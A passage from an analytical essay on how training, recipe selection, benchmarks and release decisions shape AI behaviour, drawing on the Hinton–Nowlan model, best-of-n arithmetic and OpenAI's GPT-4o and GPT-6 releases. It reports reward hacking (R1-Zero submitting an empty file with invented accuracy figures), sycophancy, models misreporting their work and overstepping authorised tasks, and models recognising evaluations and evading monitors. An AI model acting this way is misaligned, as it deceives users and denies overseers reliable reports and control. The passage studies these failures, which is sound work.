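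An ordinary gradient step differs from this ideal even in a simple model with one adjustable number per strategy. It scales the change to each strategy's number by that strategy's current probability, so rare strategies grow more slowly. With a step size of 1, the first update would raise the probability of finishing unaided from 20% to only 22%. The natural gradient, which uses a different M in Frank's law, removes this scaling and restores the exponential rule.

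In a large network, different strategies share weights. The weights that help the assistant finish a bug fix also help it write emails and follow instructions, so an update that strengthens one behaviour also alters others. The update may also change what "finish unaided" involves. For example, the assistant may now check less of its work or read the request less closely. The transmission term is then no longer zero, and correlated traits can spread without being rewarded themselves.

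Many runs also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. For GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives an exact formula for successive ideal policies and proves that the probability of success converges to a value above the starting model's. Policies trained by gradient descent stay close to this result as long as approximation, sampling and optimisation errors remain small. Experiments are needed to measure these errors in a particular network.

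### What outcome-based training does to behaviour

Rewarding results can make a model use tools more. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) first trained a model on examples of tool use, then applied reinforcement learning to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The average number of working tool calls rose from below one per attempt to about one, and accuracy improved. However, the effect depends heavily on exactly what is rewarded. In *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025), models rewarded only for completion called tools far more than necessary, while those rewarded only for precise calls left tasks incomplete.

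Persistence can also increase in a way that doesn't help the user. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) covers three text-based environments: household chores, science experiments and online shopping. The researchers replaced an agent's task with a different one and measured how far it continued with actions that suited the old task. In all three environments, ordinary reinforcement learning made a Qwen3 model with four billion weights continue with the old actions more than before. The training also reduced its attention to the words that describe the task. When the researchers added an objective based on altered task descriptions, agents continued less with the old actions, and their success rates on unfamiliar tasks were 12.7, 4.4 and 4.1 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of an agent's apparent determination to finish a task may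 therefore be a habit of continuing, which can be detected only by changing the task.

Selection by gradients may also produce models that exploit the reward itself. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which shared an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, the developers had trained V3 mainly on demonstrations and R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Both models used a command line and Python for tasks in data pipelines, log analysis, code optimisation and file reconstruction. Every task had an honest solution, and the software logged shortcuts such as reading the grader's files or faking intermediate results. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%). The gap appeared in all four kinds of task. In one run, R1-Zero had to train and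 evaluate a predictive model. It read the checking script, found that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

The two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to so many exploits. Thaman found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 on the standard tasks. Their developers combine reinforcement learning with other training for safety and helpfulness. On harder versions of the tasks, their exploit rates were 1.8% and 1.2%, compared with 22.3% for R1-Zero.

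*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that reward hacking results from optimising an imperfect measure with a capable model, not from specific training choices. Thaman's results support part of this, since all thirteen models exploited the harder tasks at least occasionally. But their rates ranged from 1.2% to 22.3%, which is hard to explain if training choices don't matter. The environment also matters. When Thaman closed off the grader's files and tightened the checks, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and task success hardly changed.

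R1-Zero's shortcuts also show that habits can carry over to new tasks, since DeepSeek released the model before this benchmark existed. Useful skills also carry over, but unevenly. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that training on Countdown improved performance on puzzles with more numbers and on solutions with unfamiliar structures. Some structures remained difficult, especially those in which one side of the calculation has most of the operations.

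*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training models on long chains of operations on a data structure improved their performance on both chains and single operations, while training on single operations barely helped with chains. Every intermediate state in a chain must be correct, since one early mistake can spoil the rest. The result gives some support to the whole-project recipe in the running example, at least for the simple skills in that experiment.

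### New abilities or old ones?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn anything new from reinforcement learning. They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at the same problems and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

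Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved. They conclude that training shifts probability towards solutions the base model could already produce, and loses some others. We would expect the first effect from the three-strategy formula. The practical reason, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), is that if no attempt at a problem succeeds, the update has no success to strengthen.

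Work on agents has produced a different result. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai (2026) varied the number of attempts and the number of interactions with the environment allowed per attempt. On tasks that required combining several pieces of tool use, the trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts. Fine-tuning on matched data had the opposite effect, which Zhai takes as evidence that the gain came from the agent's own exploration.

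Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a model must have learned before reinforcement learning. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that already had the component skills kept its advantage from reinforcement learning even at 512 attempts. When the model lacked those skills, the version without reinforcement learning caught up by 32 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had all the component skills but had seen no examples of combining them, and reinforcement learning did not improve its performance on combined problems. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that reweighting old solutions can't account for every gain. It cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned functions f and g separately, then learned f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning.

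The distinction between old and new abilities also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the task about once in a million attempts, so no realistic pass@k test would reveal the ability. If training on shorter tasks raised the success rate of each step to 90%, the model would complete 12% of the long ones. The model could already do each step some of the time, but finishing the task would be new to users. The experiments seem to support a large role for pretraining in supplying the steps and for reinforcement learning in joining them reliably.

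### Natural selection or selective breeding?

People who expect training to produce unwanted aims often compare it to natural selection. Evolution favoured traits that led to more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. They argue that rewarding a model for outward results likewise does not determine which inner aims produce those results. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* describes both processes as blind adjustment of inner parameters to get a required outward behaviour.

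The rival comparison is with selective breeding, because developers choose the text, the practice tasks and the rewards. Sheepdogs were bred for handling sheep, so it would be odd to expect them to single-mindedly maximise their number of descendants. Similarly, a model may learn behaviours that scored well in training without acquiring a general drive for high scores. Supporters add that a breeder must wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent can adjust every weight on every batch, which should make unwanted habits easier to remove. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, because a process that can store so many separate patterns has less need to find a simple, general trait such as honesty.

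Breeding is the better analogy for who sets the selection criterion, but it is less reassuring than its supporters suggest. Breeders who wanted flat-faced bulldogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. A breeder at least sees the whole animal before deciding whether to breed it, whereas the program that scores tens of thousands of attempts may check only the submitted files. R1-Zero's invented figures would have passed such a check. Developers can examine a model more broadly when they compare the results of different runs and decide how to train the next one.

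## Selection among training recipes by researchers

Gradient descent improves a model on the data, tasks and rewards used in a training run, but it doesn't show whether a different run would have worked better. For example, nobody can calculate a gradient for switching the training tasks from short exercises to whole projects. Frank notes that comparing a population of candidates has an advantage when part of a learning process has no easily calculated gradient. Researchers therefore train models in several ways and compare the results.

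### From small trials to the next model

Suppose the team behind the coding assistant wants its next version to finish more long tasks. The researchers propose changes, such as a different mix of code and prose, a stricter reward or longer practice tasks. A full-size run for each proposal would cost far too much, so they first test the changes on small models. They repeat the best few trials at larger sizes, since a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Usually they train only one recipe at full size.

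During that run, the software saves checkpoints, and the last one isn't always the best. The assistant's test scores may keep rising after it has begun to exploit faulty tests, so the researchers may prefer a checkpoint from a week earlier. They are then choosing among sets of weights that one recipe produced at different times. The recipe, with its code and data, becomes the starting point for the next model.

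One common score for pretraining is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes perplexity as the company's main measure of pretraining progress over many years. Pretraining raises the average log-probability of the correct token, and the logarithm of perplexity is that average with the sign reversed, so lower is better. On OpenAI's code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that the company credits with major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

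The recipe that achieves the best perplexity won't necessarily produce a more persistent assistant. OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to a task anyone cares about. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the company's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining. If so, researchers did not use perplexity to make the recipe choices that mattered most in those years.

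### What passes to the next model

Frank distinguishes nonheritable learning, in which a unit passes on only what it started with, from heritable learning, in which it also passes on what it learned. Learning is nonheritable when a company reuses its recipe but trains the next assistant from random weights, and heritable when it continues training the old weights.

Learning can help selection even when new models don't inherit what old ones learned. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed that such learning can make an almost impossible search easy. The paper simulated organisms whose brains have 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 arrangements of present and absent connections is useful. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor partial solutions. In the simulation without learning,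 evolution never solved the problem. Even if an organism had found the right arrangement, its offspring would probably have inherited only part of it after mating.

Hinton and Nowlan then let the organisms learn. Each of the 20 genes could be 1 (connection present), 0 (connection absent) or ? (a switch that the organism set for itself). During its life, an organism tried random switch settings and kept them if it found the good arrangement. Its offspring inherited the question marks but not the settings.

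An organism with even one wrong fixed gene cannot succeed. If all its fixed genes are right, its chances depend on how many switches remain. The last column below is based on 1,000 attempts per organism.

| Correct fixed genes | Switches left to learning | Chance per attempt | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
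| 15 | 5 | 1 in 32 | almost 100% |

Selection can now favour an organism with ten correct genes over one with five, although neither is born with the solution. The population reached the good arrangement after far fewer than a million organisms. Selection put very little pressure on the last few genes, because an organism with only a few switches almost always learns the right settings.

Selection among recipes likewise favours those from which models learn well. The whole-project recipe wins because models trained with it become good at fixing bugs, even though the recipe itself contains no fix for any bug that a customer will report. But a training run, like Hinton and Nowlan's organisms, needs a reliable way to recognise success. If models are rewarded for faked fixes, the winning recipe may be the one with which they learn to fake fixes fastest.

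Hinton and Nowlan called their example extreme and unrealistic, and accepted that learning matters much less where evolution can already make progress in small steps. Many recipe changes probably do allow this kind of progress, since a slightly better data mix tends to give a slightly better model. Frank describes an experiment by Fernando and colleagues that is closer to AI development. Each network in a population inherited its starting weights and learning rate, then trained by gradient descent for a fixed number of rounds. The program scored the networks after training but passed on only their starting values, and performance still improved.

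In population-based training, several models train in parallel with different settings, and the program periodically replaces a weak model with a copy of a strong one. It usually also alters the copied settings slightly to keep the population varied. Copying the weights passes on what the strong model has learned. Animals can't easily pass on learning through their genes, because that would require working backwards from a changed brain to the genes that would produce it.

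Suppose four copies of the coding assistant finish 30%, 34%, 38% and 42% of long tasks after a week of training. Replacing the weakest with a clone of the strongest raises the average from 36% to 39%, and all four continue from there. If the program passed on only the best settings, all four would start again from the original weights and have to relearn what they had learned in the first week.

When a company builds a new model by training an old one further, it saves computing power and keeps the old model's skills, but it also keeps habits that nobody noticed. If the old model exploited faulty tests, every model built on its weights may do so too. Training a fresh model with the same recipe would help to locate the source. If the fresh model lacks the habit, the later models probably inherited it through the weights, but if the habit reappears, the recipe produces it.

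### How much the best of *n* gains

How much does a team gain by testing more recipes? Suppose that the trait it wants, the share of long tasks finished, varies among n candidate recipes with standard deviation σ (the typical distance from the average). The team can't observe the trait directly, so it picks the candidate with the highest test score. If r is the correlation between score and trait, the expected gain over an average candidate is

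gain = i(n) · r · σ.

Here i(n) is how far the best of n scores lies above the average, in standard deviations of the score. If the candidates are independent and their scores follow a bell curve, i(n) is about 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.51 for a hundred. The formula includes r because a recipe whose score is one standard deviation above average has a trait that is, on average, only r standard deviations above average. Animal breeders use essentially the same calculation to predict the result of choosing parents.

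With r = 0.6 and σ = 0.05, ten candidates give an expected gain of 0.046 and a hundred give 0.075, only about 63% more. The team could get the same gain from ten candidates by raising r to 0.98, so a better test can help as much as 90 extra runs. In practice, r must also account for the difference in model size, because the team scores a small model to predict the trait in a large one.

The winner's score will make the gain look larger than it is, because the top-scoring recipe is often lucky as well as good, and the luck won't carry over to the full run. If each score is the true share of tasks finished plus random error, r = 0.6 implies that scores have a standard deviation of 0.05/0.6, or about 0.083. The best of ten will score about 0.13 above the average, but its real advantage is 0.046.

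The formula applies equally well to a trait that nobody wanted, if r is the correlation between the score and that trait and σ is the trait's standard deviation. (In Frank's law, the covariances in M have this effect.) Suppose the share of tasks in which the assistant exploits a faulty test has a standard deviation of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.4 with the score, because exploits sometimes earn points. The last column of the table shows how this share changes.

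| Recipes tested | i(n) | Real gain in tasks finished | Gain suggested by the winner's score | Rise in exploited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.046 | 0.128 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.075 | 0.209 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.097 | 0.270 | 0.026 |

With a hundred recipes, a single round of selection makes exploits two percentage points more common, though none of the researchers chose them. More rounds would add to this as long as the recipes continue to vary. A stricter test that deducted points for each exploit could reverse the trend. The correlation between exploits and scores would become negative, and the same search would make exploits rarer, but the researchers would have to know which exploits to look for.

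### Selecting on benchmarks

Public rankings show how such a search can go wrong. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues report that a few companies could test several variants privately before a release and withdraw scores they did not like. The most extreme case was Meta, which tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

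If a company tests 27 equally good models and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about two standard deviations above the models' true level. If, for illustration, random error in the ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, the company could gain about 20 points without having made a better model. That would be nearly enough to reorder the whole leading group in March 2026, when Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI all between 1,481 and 1,503 points. New votes collected after the company chose its model would remove the inflation.

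LMArena, which runs the rankings, disputed the paper and defended private testing as a way to find the version people prefer. Both sides can be partly right. If the 27 variants really differ, choosing the top one produces a real gain in what voters like, but its score will still exaggerate that gain. Voters' preferences also may not match what a programmer needs at the end of a long task, since a vote on one answer shows little about a model's persistence.

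Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. They found that even limited additional data from the site could improve results on ArenaHard, a set of test questions resembling those on the Arena, by up to 112%. That maximum is a relative gain, which would raise a score of 20% to about 42%. Singh and colleagues read the result as overfitting to the Arena. It is good evidence that training on questions like a benchmark's raises scores on that benchmark, but weaker evidence that the extra training did nothing for other uses.

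Benchmarks also become less useful for selecting recipes over time. Stanford HAI reports that models now reach the maximum score within months on some tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years. Once nearly every candidate scores 98% or 99%, most of the remaining difference may be error, so r falls towards zero and testing more recipes achieves little. Researchers then need a harder test, which may favour different recipes.

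### When AI systems propose and judge recipes

AI systems now do much of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

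Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not mean that Claude makes 26% of the choices among recipes, because much research work is writing code, running trials and fixing what breaks.

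Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees progress from carrying out a specified task to designing an approach, and then to deciding which problems are worth working on. Choosing a recipe for a full training run comes near the end of that progression. The news site gentic.news summarises a test of a smaller choice, in which Claude and human researchers each picked the next step in a research session. The best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. According to the same summary, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends.

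An automated researcher can propose many more candidates than a human team, but by the formula, going from a hundred candidates to a thousand raises the expected gain only from 0.075 to 0.097. An AI judge could matter more, because it affects r. It might notice weaknesses that don't show up in a benchmark score if it read every line of a failed attempt. But if it preferred answers written in its own style, that style would become a correlated trait, and a larger search would strengthen it. The winning model might then judge the next round with the same preference. People would still have set the goal, but their control over selection would depend on a judge produced by their own earlier selection.

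Automated search works best where the score is hard to game. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to make model-training code run faster. gentic.news reports speed-ups of about 3 times for an earlier Claude model and 52 times for a later one. Claude can try one change after another and keep those that shorten the running time. Few recipe choices have a criterion this clear, and faster code doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

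The best outside evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. It also found that staff used the models mainly as assistants. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement.

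Those figures don't separate better choices from faster work. If Claude only halved the time to build and run each trial, researchers could complete twice as many rounds a year, and the yearly gain could double without any improvement in i(n), r or σ. Rounds at Anthropic are already short. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026.

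OpenAI attributes a steep improvement in its own pretraining in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to its newest models. METR's estimate covers a different company and a broader measure of capability, so the two accounts don't conflict, but OpenAI's suggests that the 80% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole industry.

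Outsiders can't check either account properly. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. Such secrecy slows the horizontal transmission of recipes between firms, but it also hides how much of the selection people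 still do.

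## Selection among releases by product teams

A company can turn one set of weights into many releases. The product team behind a coding assistant sets its instructions, tools and permissions, and decides how long the harness lets it work before a person has to check its work. None of these choices requires retraining, but the same weights can perform very differently in two harnesses.

Price also varies, and it affects how much persistence users can afford. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. A bug fix that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $15 with Astra, $3 with Sol and $0.15 with Luna, so a user could make five attempts with Sol for the price of one with Astra.

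Different users can also get different versions of the same model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it planned to offer only a small group of approved users a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes this plan from the model's system card (a company's report on its safety tests).

### From internal use to retirement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released ChatGPT updates at the time. Researchers tested many small changes to training separately, then combined them into one candidate. OpenAI ran automated tests of the candidate's skills, such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff spent time talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests mainly covered the harm a malicious user could do. If the candidate still seemed better than the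 current version, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compared the two versions by users' ratings, preferences and habits.

Only some of these tests could stop a launch. A candidate could fail for giving malicious users too much help, but OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating made-up information) mostly to track progress.

By September 2026 the procedure had more stages. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model does what people intend, before its own staff could use GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, along with evaluations by two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected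 organisations received the model first, paying users received it some days later, and only a small group of trusted testers received its strongest cybersecurity functions. Governments can also add stages, by law or by agreement. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began as a limited preview under a government access process that OpenAI said should not become the long-term default.

After launch, the company can change a release's instructions or permissions, or roll it back to the previous version. Eventually it retires the release and moves users to a successor. Fitness at this level therefore depends partly on administrative decisions, since even a popular model's usage falls to zero when the company switches it off.

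### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

Before OpenAI launched the update, automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style. The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no launch test measured it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well, rather than withhold the update on subjective impressions alone. It later called this "the wrong call".

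The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test judged the result partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please raters would look better in the trial. The testers' unease was vague, but their opinions had not been used for that reward, which was a good reason to give their unease more weight.

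Testing the changes separately may also have hidden the problem. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Five changes can be combined in 32 ways, including none of them, and testing each one alone covers only five.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Rewriting the prompt was quicker because it didn't require changing the weights.

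A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt of the faulty version and compared it with the one in use after the rollback. Fortune (2025) reports that he found changes that could have caused the flattery. But since OpenAI had rewritten the prompt as an emergency fix, some of the differences may be part of that fix rather than the cause of the flattery.

OpenAI then committed to testing for sycophancy before launch and to treating behavioural problems, including deception, as grounds for blocking a release even if the A/B tests looked good.

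### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did hold back a model because of its behaviour. On 28 September 2026, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, mentioned these evaluations to the Wall Street Journal, which did not identify them.

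Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less risk of unauthorised behaviour. So the company rejected a candidate that was probably better at finishing tasks than the model it kept selling.

This time the evidence against the release came from tests of the relevant behaviour, and OpenAI did not have to weigh it against approval from live users. The press reports give no failure rates, so it is unclear how far the model fell short. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny because its agents had broken into outside systems that summer. This one case shows that alignment tests can stop a flagship release, but not how often they would do so under less scrutiny.

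A day later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it describes as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives these results from OpenAI's own tests:

| Result | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a safety stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

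Digital Trends calls the third model "Astra", but OpenAI's launch post compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra, so the figures are presumably not for the shelved model. Sol behaved much better than its predecessor and slightly worse than the flagship already on sale.

### What stayed in the lineage

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. By then, the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

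According to the system card quoted by thezvi, both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "Blocker Deception". OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for giving false accounts of its actions and for going beyond authorised tasks. Omitting obstacles is similar to the first fault, though not the same, and the quoted summary does not list the second among the regressions.

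The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 reports its work more honestly than the shelved model did. The omissions appear in both Astra and Sol, which suggests that the cause may be something they share, such as training data or a reward. If so, discarding one set of weights would not remove the cause.

A model shelved as a product can still contribute to later models. Researchers can continue training from its weights, use its answers as training data for another model, or run its recipe again. They can also go back to the weights of an earlier release. Bloomberg's report does not mention which of these OpenAI did. According to OpenAI, a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra had restarted on 28 August, a month before the company announced the shelving. That run may have contributed to GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, both or neither.

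Most likely, OpenAI brought the overreach back to about its earlier level, but some of the misreporting survived or returned. To find out whether the weights carried the misreporting, the company could train a fresh model with the same recipe, as with the assistant that exploits faulty tests. It could also test GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tasks.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the coding assistant passes n safety tests without a failure. If it fails on a fraction p of tasks, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

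(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.0003, or 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't establish that. In 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each made only one request a week, a failure rate at the bound would mean 150,000 failures a week. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests.

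The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose that 1% of customers' tasks involve a live database and none of the tests do. The assistant could fail on all of those tasks, causing 10,000 failures per million uses, and still pass every test. Similarly, no number of tests for other faults could have shown that GPT-4o wasn't sycophantic.

One remedy is to build tests from real work. The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a forecast of misbehaviour from simulated use, based on tasks that OpenAI's staff give to Codex, its coding tool. These tasks are closer to ordinary use than invented puzzles are, though a hospital or a bank would make different requests. Stress tests deliberately concentrate on difficult situations, so the 23.5% in the table is not the share of customers' sessions in which Sol tries to get around a warning.

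A model that can tell when it is being tested creates a harder problem, because if it behaves better under test, more tests of the same kind will only produce more clean results. According to passages quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi predicts that future versions will recognise every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. The reported findings support the argument that breeder control based on behaviour is itself unsafe.

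Choosing among several candidates weakens the evidence further. If 20 candidates each fail 300 times in a million, each has a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests cleanly, so on average one will pass by luck. The team would need new tests to detect this, just as it would for the top score among many training recipes.

### More initiative or less

Product teams have a reason to favour initiative, since people use assistants to get work done. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a customer's hardest projects. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. This advertising shows what OpenAI expects customers to pay for, but it is weaker evidence of what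 customers would choose if they could try a bolder and a more cautious version of the same model.

Restraint is also a selling point. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as "more reliable at respecting user intent and safety constraints", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. If an assistant deletes a customer's data, its maker may lose the contract, face a damages claim and lose the trust of other customers. Overreach can also bring political trouble. The same article reports that Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI for being slow to report an intrusion into a public health portal. According to Rai, an experimental model carried out the intrusion, so the incident shows how overreach can harm a company, not what users think of a released product.

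Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a cautious version of an AI assistant finishes 60% of tasks unaided and a bold version finishes 90%, and that each unaided finish saves the user $20 worth of time. The bold version then saves users an extra $6 per task on average. But if it also causes $5,000 of damage once in every 500 tasks, the damage costs an average of $10 per task, and users would be better off with the cautious version.

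A short trial would probably favour the bold version anyway. In 200 tasks, the chance of seeing no damage is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%, while the time savings would be obvious. The bold version is worth having only if it does damage less than about once in 830 tasks, and by the 3/n rule, showing that would take 2,500 tasks without damage. A/B tests therefore tend to favour initiative when its benefits are small and frequent and its harms are rare and large. Safety tests and legal departments favour caution, and may favour it too much if nobody counts the work that a cautious assistant leaves undone.

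The trade-offs Jain described in safety and alignment aren't fixed, since better training can evidently improve both a model's capability and its safety. GPT-6.1 Sol scored seven percentage points higher than GPT-6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and its failure rate in the computer-use stress test was three-quarters lower.

Permissions can also let the coding assistant be persistent without giving it more authority. It could work through the night on a copy of the project and wait for approval before changing the original. That would limit the damage from overreach, but it would not make the assistant's morning report accurate. If the report omits a failing test, the user may approve a broken fix. A user who has learned not to trust the report must check everything by hand, which uses up much of the time the assistant saved.

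## Selection among firms by markets

A product team can choose the cautious version of its assistant and still lose its customers to a firm that sells a bolder one. Firms in a market grow or shrink without anyone deciding which ones should. Economists have long used evolutionary ideas to explain how this process can produce sensible results that nobody planned.

### Survival without foresight

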